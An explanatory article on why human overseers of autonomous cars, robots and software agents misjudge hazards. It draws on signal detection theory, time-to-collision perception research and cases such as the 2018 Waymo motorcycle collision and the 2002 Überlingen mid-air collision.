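# Reliability of human oversight when overseers misjudge hazards in autonomous systems

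## What does it mean for an overseer to misjudge a hazard?

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person who can stop it, correct it or take over from it. Overseers include the safety driver in a self-driving test car, the operator beside a factory robot, and the engineer who approves or blocks the actions of a software agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement as a way to mitigate the risks that remain after technical safeguards, and warns that overseers can introduce errors of their own.

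A safety driver approaches a queue of stationary cars at 50 km/h. The gap closes, she feels no deceleration, and she brakes hard, believing that a collision is imminent. Her belief is false, because the car has already detected the queue and would have braked a moment later, more gently, and stopped several metres short.

To a bystander, her stop could look like either of two events that involve no false belief about danger. In the first, the driver knows that the car will stop by itself but brakes anyway out of impatience. This is a poor choice of action, as is swerving into an occupied lane when the driver rightly sees a collision coming but braking would have been enough. In the second, the driver sees a child at the kerb, estimates a one in ten chance that the child will step out, and slows down. The child stays put. Slowing turned out to be unnecessary, but that doesn't mean she was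 wrong about the danger, since the chance may have been exactly one in ten.

The driver's belief was false if what she expected differs from what was going to happen. Her choice was poor if, given what she believed, she had a better option. We can only tell whether her judgement is reasonable by looking at many cases. If children step out on about a tenth of the occasions when she puts the chance at a tenth, her beliefs are well calibrated, even though nine tenths of her interventions on those occasions will turn out to have been unnecessary if she intervenes every time.

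### The four outcomes

A hazard, in what follows, is a situation in which harm would follow if the system carried on as it was going to. An intervention is any act by which the overseer stops, blocks or replaces what the system was doing. Crossing the two gives the four outcomes that Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out for anyone who must sort ambiguous signals into two classes. Put in terms of oversight:

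| | Hazard | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer intervenes** | needed intervention | false alarm |
| **Overseer holds back** | miss | correct restraint |

These cells record outcomes but not what the overseer believed, so the driver who slowed for the child is in the same cell as the driver who misread the queue. An overseer can even make a needed intervention by luck, if she brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there just as the car is about to run a red light.

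Sorting real events into the cells requires knowing what would have happened without an intervention. If the overseer doesn't intervene, engineers can see whether harm follows. If she does, the event that would have tested her judgement never happens, and the record shows a stopped car and no damage whether or not she prevented a collision. Engineers can try to tell these cases apart with counterfactual simulation, which replays the event without the intervention, but this only estimates what the system would have done.

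Often the only record that something went wrong is a person's opinion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains, which found that 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation. That figure covers how people check agents' work in general, not emergency stops in particular, but it gives some idea of how often a person's verdict is the main evidence of this.

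### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer who intervenes too often may be bad at telling danger from safety, or good at it but quick to act. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes these two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in general in the same terms, with overseers gathering cues until they think the evidence warrants intervening.

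In the model, every situation gives the overseer some amount of evidence of danger (a closing gap, say, with no deceleration). Hazardous situations give more of it on average. But the amounts vary, and the two bell curves overlap, so some safe situations look worse than some dangerous ones. The overseer sets a cut-off and intervenes whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two rates summarise what she does: the hit rate H, the share of hazards in which she intervenes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of safe situations in which she intervenes. From these come the two quantities of interest:

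d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. The overseer wants more evidence before acting when c is positive and less when it is negative. Lynn and colleagues point out that, for a given d′, she can't reduce misses without adding false alarms.

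Suppose that an overseer watches 10,000 situations, of which 50 are hazardous. The base rate of hazards is then 0.5%. She has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so she:

- intervenes in 45 of the 50 hazards and misses 5;
- intervenes in 199 of the 9,950 safe situations and leaves the other 9,751 alone.

Of her 244 interventions, 45 (about 18%) were necessary. Her d′ is 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3, and her c is about 0.39.

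By any ordinary standard this is a good overseer. Her d′ puts the two curves more than three standard deviations apart, and her positive c means that she leans *against* intervening. More than four fifths of her interventions were unnecessary all the same, because safe situations outnumber hazards by 199 to 1 and even 2% of a very large number is a lot. (That 199 is both the count of false alarms and the odds of safety is an accident of the figures.)

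Her employer can see only the log, which contains 244 interventions, 5 accidents and 9,751 uneventful situations. Her hit rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the interventions was necessary, to 98% (244 out of 249), if all of them were. Nobody can calculate her d′ or c from the log without an independent way to tell which interventions were necessary.

The hit rate alone isn't very informative either. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this criticism of research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, in *Beyond detection rate*. Detection rates fall over a long watch, and researchers have tended to attribute the fall to lost sensitivity, but a stricter criterion would also cause it. The false-alarm rate distinguishes the two explanations, since lost sensitivity raises it and a stricter criterion lowers it. Suppose the overseer above goes from catching 90% of hazards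 to catching 75%. If only her criterion changed, her false alarms would fall from 199 to about 39. If only her sensitivity fell, they would rise to about 740. Retraining her to recognize hazards would make sense only in the second case. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that when false alarms are already close to zero, they can't fall any further, so the two explanations become indistinguishable.

Experimenters can supply the missing ground truth by constructing cases whose correct answers they know. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with five language models acting as overseers, which had to accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the overseers were always shown the review that exposed the fault. The experimenters varied how detailed an account of the assistant's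 checking came with the recommendation, and whether each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. Without those labels, adding a detailed account raised false alarms from 39% to 60% of correct recommendations, while the overseers still caught almost every error. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the overseers had become more suspicious (c went from −0.94 to −1.59), not because they had become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones (d′ was 2.4 without the account and 2.7 with it).

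This result calls for caution because the hit rates are so close to 100% that the exact value of d′ depends on a statistical correction for extreme rates. The effect also came from three of the five models, while the other two barely changed. The result doesn't cover errors that an overseer has to search for.

### When false alarms are rational

Where should the cut-off be? Intervening is worthwhile when holding back has the higher expected cost, that is, when

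P(hazard, given the evidence) × cost of a miss > P(safe, given the evidence) × cost of a false alarm.

Bayes' rule turns this into a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is in a hazardous situation than in a safe one:

optimal threshold = (odds that a situation is safe) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) derives the same rule and defines each cost relative to the correct response. The cost of a miss is how much worse the outcome is when the overseer lets a real hazard run than when she acts on it. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse the outcome is when she intervenes needlessly than when she leaves a safe system alone.

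With 199 safe situations for every hazard, an overseer who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should intervene only when the evidence is at least 199 times as likely in a hazardous situation as in a safe one. If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the threshold is 1. She should then intervene as soon as the evidence points towards danger at all, even though the chance of a hazard at that threshold is only 1 in 200. Here is what three ratios of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is imply for an overseer whose d′ stays at 3.3.

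| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Optimal threshold | Hazards caught (of 50) | False alarms | Share of interventions that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| 55 | 3.6 | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 199 | 1 | 48 | 475 | 9% |

The middle row shows the overseer from the example. Her behaviour is optimal if a miss is about 55 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 199 times as bad, she intervenes too little, and a better policy would more than double her false alarms. A ratio of 199 seems modest when a miss kills a pedestrian and a false alarm spills a coffee. The overseer in the top row makes by far the fewest errors but misses nearly half of the hazards.

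So a high count of unnecessary interventions is weak evidence of misjudgment, and it isn't evidence of good judgment either. Chen and colleagues calculated that the extra suspicion of their AI overseers would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm, and they assumed that half of all recommendations were faulty. At a base rate of 0.5%, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, a miss would have to be about 3,000 times as harmful. People also may not set their threshold by the actual harms and odds. Lynn and colleagues report that participants in detection experiments don't easily adapt to the payoffs they face, and that people tend to overestimate how often rare events occur. An overseer who believes that 2% of situations are hazardous, when 0.5% are, will set her threshold at about a quarter of its proper value, however well she reads each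 scene.

The defence that misses do far more harm than false alarms also has limits, because intervening can itself be dangerous. Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a robot that halts in mid-lift may drop its load. Suppose that one needless intervention in ten causes harm as bad as a miss. The overseer in the bottom row then prevents about 48 accidents and causes about 48, so she is no better than having no overseer. The overseer in the middle row reaches that point when about 23% of needless interventions cause such harm. The formula can account for this by giving false alarms more weight, which raises the threshold, but a ratio of 199 to 1 can no longer serve as an excuse. Maniscalco and colleagues note that the rule also assumes that acting on a real signal is better than missing it. No threshold is optimal when that assumption fails, for example when grabbing the wheel in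 the last half second makes the crash worse.

The defence also fails when somebody later treats the intervention as evidence that a hazard was present. An overseer can consistently brake at a 2% chance of collision while believing that there will probably be no collision, so a log that files her braking under "hazard" attributes to her a belief she never held. In the example, such a log would contain 244 hazards, 199 of them nonexistent, and would give an estimated base rate of 2.4%, nearly five times the true figure. This matters because engineers use interventions both to train systems and to measure how safe they are. The problem gets worse as missed hazards become more harmful relative to needless interventions. In the table, the policy suited to the largest imbalance between the two is also the one whose interventions are the least reliable guide to where the hazards were.

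### Which part of oversight fails

An overseer can fail without misjudging anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight takes four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference. A broken stop button removes it.
- *Epistemic access*: she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation.
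- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep her mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, and has no motive to ignore it or add to it.

An overseer who misjudges a hazard lacks epistemic access. The driver at the queue had a working brake pedal, was awake and meant well, but she didn't know what her own car was about to do. Sterz and colleagues put "what the system is doing" first on their list of things an overseer will need to understand. In their account, an overseer may be unsure about a good deal so long as she knows enough to do her job. The driver who slowed for the child can meet this condition, because she had a sound estimate of the odds even though she had no idea what the child would do.

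They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though they warn against reading this as a legal test. An uncomfortable consequence for employers is that an overseer who could not have known the car would stop is not to blame for the needless stop, or for the car that ran into the back of hers, even if her job description makes her the responsible person.

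Gaube and colleagues divide the epistemic part of the overseer's job into three questions: whether she has the right information, can detect it, and interprets it correctly. For example, the car's plan to brake half a second later may not appear on any display, or it may appear on a screen below her line of sight while she watches the road. Or she may see the brake symbol light up and mistake it for a warning.

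## Why do people misjudge danger when they watch an autonomous system?

The driver at the queue couldn't see her car's plan, but she could see the queue, and people can judge from sight alone how soon they will reach something. A nearing object fills more and more of the view, which psychologists call looming. If θ is the angle that the object fills at the eye, the time left before contact is

τ = θ ÷ (rate of change of θ).

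This works because an object of width w at distance D fills an angle of about w/D, and when the gap closes at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of about wv/D². Dividing the first by the second cancels the width and leaves D/v, the time to collision (TTC), so the observer doesn't need to know the object's size, distance or speed. For example, a car 1.8 m wide and 45 m away fills 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the angle grows by 0.0133 radians per second, which gives a τ of 3.0 seconds. DeLucia, Oberfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration*, note that the ratio applies to a direct approach and helps only if the angle grows fast enough for the observer to detect. D/v also assumes that neither party changes speed, which is a particular problem for someone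 watching an autonomous system.

### Judging the moment of arrival

Kiefer, Cassar and colleagues (2005), in *Surprise Braking Trials, Time-to-Collision Judgments, and “First Look” Maneuvers*, measured these judgements on a test track with 51 drivers from three age groups between 20 and 70. Each driver approached the dummy rear end of a car at a steady speed. When the TTC reached 3.6 or 5.6 seconds, the driver's glasses turned opaque and an experimenter took over the controls. The driver then pressed a button when she thought she would have hit the dummy.

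Most presses came too early. The ratio of judged to actual time averaged between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the speeds, so a driver with 3.6 seconds left typically responded as if she had between 1.4 and 2.5. Drivers did about as well after a one-second glimpse as after ten seconds of continuous viewing, and mental arithmetic during the approach didn't lengthen their estimates. Kiefer and colleagues took this as evidence that drivers use a fast visual cue like τ rather than a slower calculation from distance and speed. But τ can't be the only cue, because estimates were shorter when the driver's own speed was higher and longer when the closing speed was higher. Someone relying only on τ would show neither effect. *Temporal context shapes multicue integration in auditory time-to-contact judgments* lists other information people may use, including elapsed time and expectations based on context.

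In a 1990 experiment by Schiff and Oldak, people who watched a car approach and then vanish also responded too early. According to *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds*, they underestimated its arrival time by 20% to 40%.

This looks like a bias towards false alarms, but Kiefer and colleagues mention two other explanations. Drivers may mark the moment when they would have to act, or they may include a safety margin. In either case, the driver responds early without being wrong about when the collision would happen. *Action ability modulates time-to-collision judgments* gives some support to the safety margin explanation, because people whose movement the experimenters had restricted expected collisions sooner, as a cautious person would if they couldn't easily get out of the way. They also expected threatening objects to arrive sooner than harmless ones. The design of the experiments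 can affect the estimates too. In *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli*, participants underestimated arrival times of 4 to 5 seconds but not of 3 seconds. This may be because people's estimates drift towards the average of the times they have been seeing, which lengthens their estimates of the shortest ones.

The bias can reverse when the observer isn't in the object's path. Wilson and Lei (2025), in *The effects of automation level and takeover lead time on time-to-collision judgments*, had 17 people watch two objects move across a screen and judge when they would meet. Overall, people expected the collision too late. An operator who stands to one side while a robot arm swings towards a pallet has a similar view, and this error would make her miss real hazards. The sample was small and the display simplified, so the result needs replication before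 factory designers rely on it.

### A safe stop that looks like a crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 45 m ahead. It has detected the vehicle and will brake at 4 m/s² after 0.9 seconds. It covers 13.5 m before braking and 28.1 m while braking, 41.6 m in all, so it stops 3.4 m behind the stopped vehicle.

| Time from now | Gap | Speed | TTC at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
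| 0 s | 45.0 m | 15.0 m/s | 3.0 s |
| 0.9 s (braking starts) | 31.5 m | 15.0 m/s | 2.1 s |
| 3.0 s | 8.8 m | 6.6 m/s | 1.3 s |
| 4.65 s (car at rest) | 3.4 m | 0 | none |

The watcher sees a gap closing at 15 m/s with no braking, assumes the car will keep moving that way, and expects a crash in 3 seconds. Her estimate of the time to collision is exactly right at that speed, though she may feel that she has less time if she is like the drivers on the test track. When she expected the impact, the car would still have been nearly 9 m away and slowing.

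For the first 0.9 seconds, this car looks exactly like one that has failed to detect the obstacle. The two cars differ in what they are about to do, so better eyesight wouldn't help an overseer tell them apart.

Once braking starts, the view contains enough information to tell whether the car will stop in time. At constant speed the TTC falls by one second every second. Under steady braking that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle, it falls by half a second every second, and any slower fall means that the car will stop short. D. N. Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers brake by keeping the decline near this value. Rock and Greville-Harris (2006) examined this strategy in *Tau(dot) as a potential control variable in visually guided braking*. In the example the TTC begins to fall at 0.44 seconds per second as soon as the brakes act, slightly slower than the limit of 0.5. Yilmaz and Warren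 (1995), in *Visual Control of Braking*, compared this rule with one in which the driver works out the deceleration she needs from distance and speed. That method would also reassure the watcher, because when braking starts the car needs to decelerate at 3.6 m/s² and is decelerating at 4.

It is doubtful that watchers use such information. In *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors*, Wögerbauer, Hecht and Wessels (2023) showed 44 students a car approaching on a monitor. The car held its speed, sped up or slowed down (the last two at 2 m/s²), then vanished after 2 seconds. The set of distances and speeds at which it vanished was the same for all three kinds of approach. The students pressed a key when they thought the car would have arrived if it had continued to hold its speed, speed up or slow down as before. Their estimates were nearly the same for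 all three, as if every car had continued at the speed it had when it vanished.

Wessels, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, give the size of the resulting error. If T is the true time to arrival, v the speed at the moment of judgement and a the acceleration, an observer who ignores acceleration will estimate

D/v = T + aT²/(2v).

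A vehicle that is doing 28 km/h, gains 2 m/s every second and will arrive in 3 seconds seems to be 4.2 seconds away. Overestimating the time is dangerous because it makes overseers more likely to miss a hazard. For a braking vehicle, a is negative and the estimate is too short. In the 45 m example, the estimate is 2.1 seconds when braking starts, but the car never arrives, so the equation for T has no solution.

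Wessels and colleagues also tried to correct the error with training. Twenty people in virtual reality judged approaching cars, and after each of 180 of their 420 trials, they learned how early or late they had been. Their average error fell from 1.08 seconds to 0.57 because they became more cautious and shortened all their estimates, but they still didn't distinguish accelerating cars from steady ones. They had already expected a car moving at a steady 28 km/h to arrive too soon, and that error grew.

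These participants stood by a virtual road or sat at a monitor, whereas a safety driver inside the car can feel it brake, so she has a better chance of noticing. But she may not have time to wait for the car to brake. Kiefer and colleagues assumed that a driver takes 1.52 seconds to react and that the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act. If an emergency stop decelerates the car at 8 m/s², it takes 14 m, and the brakes must start working within 2.06 seconds. The driver then has to decide within 0.34 seconds, more than half a second before the car would start braking by itself. If the total delay were only 1 second, she could decide as late as 1.06 seconds and could watch the car brake for 0.16 seconds first. If she waits until she is sure that the car has failed, she will be too late whenever it really has. This time pressure pushes a careful overseer towards false alarms.

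Projecting present motion forward can also hide a danger. A car waiting at a junction has no TTC until it pulls out in front of a lorry. A software agent's current action can hide a danger in the same way. An engineer who sees an agent list the files in a folder can't tell whether its next command will copy or delete them.

### Felt risk and measured risk

If watchers judge danger by the motion they can see, that motion should predict how much danger they feel. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people who watched short clips of an automated car on a motorway, dealing with hard braking and merging traffic. They inferred how felt risk rose and fell within each event, trained a neural network to predict it from the vehicles' movements, and tested the network on events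 left out of training. The network relied more on cues of conflict with other vehicles as felt risk rose, and more on cues of stability again as it fell.

Felt risk also tended to fall more slowly than it had risen, which would leave a watcher uneasy, and perhaps ready to intervene, after the danger had passed. Some of this asymmetry comes from the method, because He and colleagues required their curves to rise quickly and recover slowly. They based that shape on continuous risk ratings from people in a driving simulator. When they rebuilt the curves for nine simulator events from a few ratings each, the results matched the continuous ratings well, with an average error of 0.29 on a ten-point scale. However, all nine events were of the same type, in which a merging car brakes hard.

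Ratings like these record how people felt, so they can't show by themselves that anyone misjudged the danger. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) suggests that a driver's sense of risk may differ from the objective risk because automated driving is imperfect and its workings are opaque. It gives this as a reason to study both, but doesn't quantify the difference. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reviews questionnaires, sliders and devices that record how hard a passenger presses, and calls them all subjective and prone to bias. It also reports that facial emotion recognition, a possible alternative, did not detect when people felt unsafe.

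Measures of "objective" risk can also be misleading. Researchers often calculate this risk from distances and speeds, as they do with TTC. In the 45 m example, the TTC drops to 1.3 seconds even though the car was always going to stop in time. Researchers who treated a low TTC as danger would therefore record the frightened watcher as correct. They would need to know what the car was going to do to find out that she was mistaken.

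### Expectation and trust

Because the working car and the failed car look alike at 45 m, the watcher has to decide based on what she expects of the car. If a miss is 55 times as bad as a needless stop, as in the earlier example, braking is worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 56. She should not brake if she believes that the car overlooks one stopped vehicle in a thousand, but she should if she saw it overlook one yesterday and now puts the chance at 1 in 20, even though the scene is identical.

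Expectations can also make people misread their instruments. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had identified the aircraft as a possible F-14 fighter. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing throughout. The US Navy's official inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the system had worked correctly and that stress and expectation had probably led crew members to distort the data unknowingly to fit the attack they expected, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment".

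The Vincennes crew were watching an aircraft, not an autonomous system, so the case applies to oversight only by analogy. Accurate altitude data was available and the false alarm still happened, so giving overseers the right information may not be enough. A crew that expected an airliner could presumably have mistaken a real fighter for one.

Overseers often base their expectations of a system on its past performance. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, describe aversion to algorithms and over-reliance on them as opposite problems in how people treat AI systems. An averse overseer intervenes when the system is doing well, while an over-reliant one lets it continue when it isn't. Aversion may develop quickly. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues which found that people lose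 trust in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. An overseer who has just seen a system fail is therefore likely to overestimate the chance of another failure and raise false alarms, unless the first failure reveals a fault that will recur.

After a long run of successes, an overseer has reason to expect another and some reason to stop looking, which may matter more than misjudging the danger. In another of their experiments, Kiefer and colleagues distracted drivers just before the car ahead braked unexpectedly. A test driver in the passenger seat had to step in on 13.2% of the trials without a collision warning and 6.8% of those with one. Each time, the driver had been looking down at a phone. Together with the finding that a one-second glimpse is enough to judge time to collision, this suggests that drivers miss hazards more because they are looking away than because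 they estimate badly. However, these people were driving the car themselves and the experimenters had arranged the distraction, so the experiment shows that looking away is dangerous but not that reliance on automation makes people do it.

It is also hard to tell from real accidents whether a driver relied too much on the system. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises, hit a lorry that was turning across its path, and the driver died. According to Tesla, neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Awad and colleagues report that investigators found no evidence for a rumour that he had been watching a film. He may have missed the lorry because he relied too much on Autopilot, or he may have been paying attention and been unable to see it.

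### The prospect of blame

Awad and colleagues studied whom people blame when a human and a machine share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. In their stories, one driver steers and a second can take over, and either can be the human. In a "bad intervention," the first driver is on a safe course and the second takes over and swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention," the first driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second does nothing.

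In the second of their three studies, 382 participants rated the shared-control cars in each kind of story. A human supervising a machine received an average of about 83 points of blame for a bad intervention and 70 for a missed one. These averages are calculated from the regression coefficients that Awad and colleagues published, and the researchers didn't test the difference between the two. A machine that failed to avoid the pedestrian also received less blame when a human was supervising it (about 60 points) than when it drove alone (about 76). People rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so a lower opinion of the machine's abilities doesn't explain why it received less blame. The effect disappeared in the third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

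An overseer who had read these results would have reason to fear both errors. But someone dies in every story, while most needless stops on a road hurt nobody. A miss is much more likely to result in a victim and an investigation, so an overseer who wants to avoid blame will usually do best to stop early. The same motive could make her hesitate if stopping is dangerous or her manager counts the stops. Awad and colleagues recorded onlookers' verdicts and did not observe anyone supervising a machine, so the effect on overseers' behaviour is an inference.

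Blame also differs from the other causes because it needn't change what the overseer believes. She can brake even when she is confident that the car will stop, to avoid being blamed by her employer.

### Watching through a camera

A remote supervisor sees a vehicle's surroundings on a screen, which leaves out some of the cues available on the road. Kiefer and colleagues note that simulated scenes offer less peripheral vision and poorer binocular cues to distance than the real road. Cavallo and Laurent had earlier found in a track experiment that both affect judgements of TTC. The supervisor also can't feel the vehicle brake, and may not hear it. Wessels and colleagues report that in their earlier work the sound of a combustion engine helped people allow for acceleration, while that of an electric car helped much less.

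The size of the picture also matters. People tend to expect large objects to arrive sooner than small ones, even when the small one will arrive first. DeLucia and colleagues call this the size-arrival effect and explain it as reliance on the rule of thumb that bigger means nearer, instead of on the more dependable τ. Wögerbauer and colleagues measured it by changing the size of an approaching car on a monitor while keeping its arrival time the same. In their first experiment, 18 students estimated an average of 2.87 seconds for a normal-sized car and 2.40 seconds for one three times as large. In the second, shrinking the car to a third of its normal size raised the estimate from 3.19 to 3.43 seconds. A supervisor who watches a vehicle's surroundings in one small tile among many may therefore expect trouble too late, and one who enlarges the picture may expect it too soon.

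Even at normal size, the students' estimates in the first experiment were late by almost a second, when the true times averaged 2.0 seconds. Drivers on the real track had been early. The two tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the screen alone, and Wögerbauer and colleagues warn that absolute errors in such tasks are hard to interpret because people recalibrate during the task. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a remote supervisor shares the early bias of a driver on the road.

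Transmission delay adds another error. If the picture arrives 0.3 seconds late, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 4.5 m further on than it appears, and a supervisor who correctly reads a time to collision of 3.0 seconds from her screen actually has only 2.7 seconds. In the 45 m example, with the braking response that Kiefer and colleagues assumed, she would have 0.04 seconds to decide.

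## How does a mistaken judgement turn into a harmful intervention?

A needless stop on an empty road delays the vehicle by a few seconds, but on a busy road it can put the vehicle in somebody else's path or cut short a manoeuvre that was already dealing with the danger. An overseer can also do harm without touching the controls, by giving the system false information that it acts on. Whenever she takes over, control passes from a system that was working to a person who may need a second or two to catch up.

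### The car behind

The car in the earlier example, travelling at 15 m/s, would have stopped 3.4 m short of the stationary vehicle. Suppose a second car is following 15 m behind at the same speed. Its driver reacts 1.5 seconds after the brake lights come on, then brakes at 6 m/s². He covers 22.5 m while reacting and 18.75 m while braking, a total of 41.25 m. To stop without a collision, he has the 15 m gap plus the distance the car in front covers while braking.

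| Braking of the car in front | Its braking distance | Room for the follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² (the car's own plan) | 28.1 m | 43.1 m | follower stops 1.9 m short |
| 8 m/s² (the overseer's stop) | 14.1 m | 29.1 m | follower hits the car at 12 m/s |

The overseer's car has already stopped when the car behind hits it at about 44 km/h. If she braked at the very start, her car is still 31 m from the vehicle she was afraid of hitting.

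The follower can stop in time only if the car in front brakes at 4.3 m/s² or less. The overseer could have stayed within that limit and still stopped before the obstacle, but only if her brakes had begun to act within 1.25 seconds. With the 1.72 seconds that Kiefer and colleagues allowed for a driver to react and the brakes to respond, she would have had to brake at 5.9 m/s², which is too hard for the follower to stop in time. So even if the car really had failed to detect the obstacle and she was right to brake, her braking would have led to a rear-end collision. That would probably have been better than running into a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s. After a false alarm, the people in both cars suffer the same rear-end collision even though she didn't need to intervene.

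### The motorcyclist in Mountain View

On 19 October 2018, a test driver overseeing a Waymo car in Mountain View, California, swerved instead of braking. According to Waymo's account in the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), the car was driving itself at about 21 mph (34 km/h) in the second lane when a car to its left began to move into that lane to get round a truck. The test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to move right, into the third lane. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake, and the motorcycle and the rear corner of Waymo's car collided. The rider reported injuries and went to hospital.

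In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's chief executive wrote that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist and had acted to avoid "what he thought would be a collision". If Waymo's simulation is correct, the driver cancelled a manoeuvre in which the car would have slowed down and moved over slightly within its lane without hitting anyone.

This was plausibly a false alarm, but the evidence is thin and comes only from Waymo, which had an obvious interest in the result. The state form confirms the takeover but doesn't mention a simulation, and TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* pointed out that Waymo had released no data to support its claim. Any such simulation also has to assume how the other driver and the motorcyclist would have behaved if the car had stayed in its lane.

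The driver also wrongly treated the lane on his right as empty, an error that doesn't depend on the simulation. Even if he was right about the car on his left, the swerve would have injured the motorcyclist. His false alarm, if it was one, gave him a reason to swerve, and the swerve was harmful because he missed the motorcyclist.

Waymo correctly ticked "conventional mode" on the form, because the driver was steering at the moment of impact. An analyst who counts only crashes in autonomous mode will therefore leave this one out, although it happened because someone was overseeing an autonomous car.

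### Two plans for one conflict

An intervention that would be safe by itself can be fatal if another part of the system is already responding to the same danger. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 ft under a single air traffic controller in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, it tells one to climb and the other to descend.

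The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and radio recordings in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly. His message takes almost eight seconds. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts to descend. At the same moment, TCAS advises it to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
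| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's pilot starts to follow the advice. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports the descent by radio. The controller doesn't notice the message. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft. |

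The controller was right that the aircraft were in danger, though he noticed late. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had put his radar system into a reduced mode without the visual conflict alert, and he didn't know the alert was off. He gave his first instruction seven seconds before TCAS gave its advice, so the two did not yet conflict. His second instruction did contradict the advice, but no automatic link showed him what TCAS had advised. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he turned back to a third aircraft, presumably because he thought he had solved the problem.

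The controller's plan might well have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 ft when the two aircraft met, so it would have passed about that far below the Boeing, although the BFU notes that the controller's instruction came too late to guarantee the required separation. TCAS's instructions would probably have worked too if the Tupolev had climbed. Instead, the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS, so both descended.

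The Tupolev's crew were overseers as well, since they had to decide whether to act on the automatic advice. Their copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "descend?" The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly, then pushed the nose down again after the controller repeated the instruction. The controller also told them the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when their own display had shown it coming from the left. Meanwhile the navigator wrongly said the Boeing would pass beneath them. Both aircraft were descending and met at the same height, but anyone who believed him had a good reason not to descend.

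The BFU faulted the crew for not considering that the other aircraft had very likely received the opposite advice. But it also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew did not simply disobey. Only the Boeing's crew escaped criticism, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

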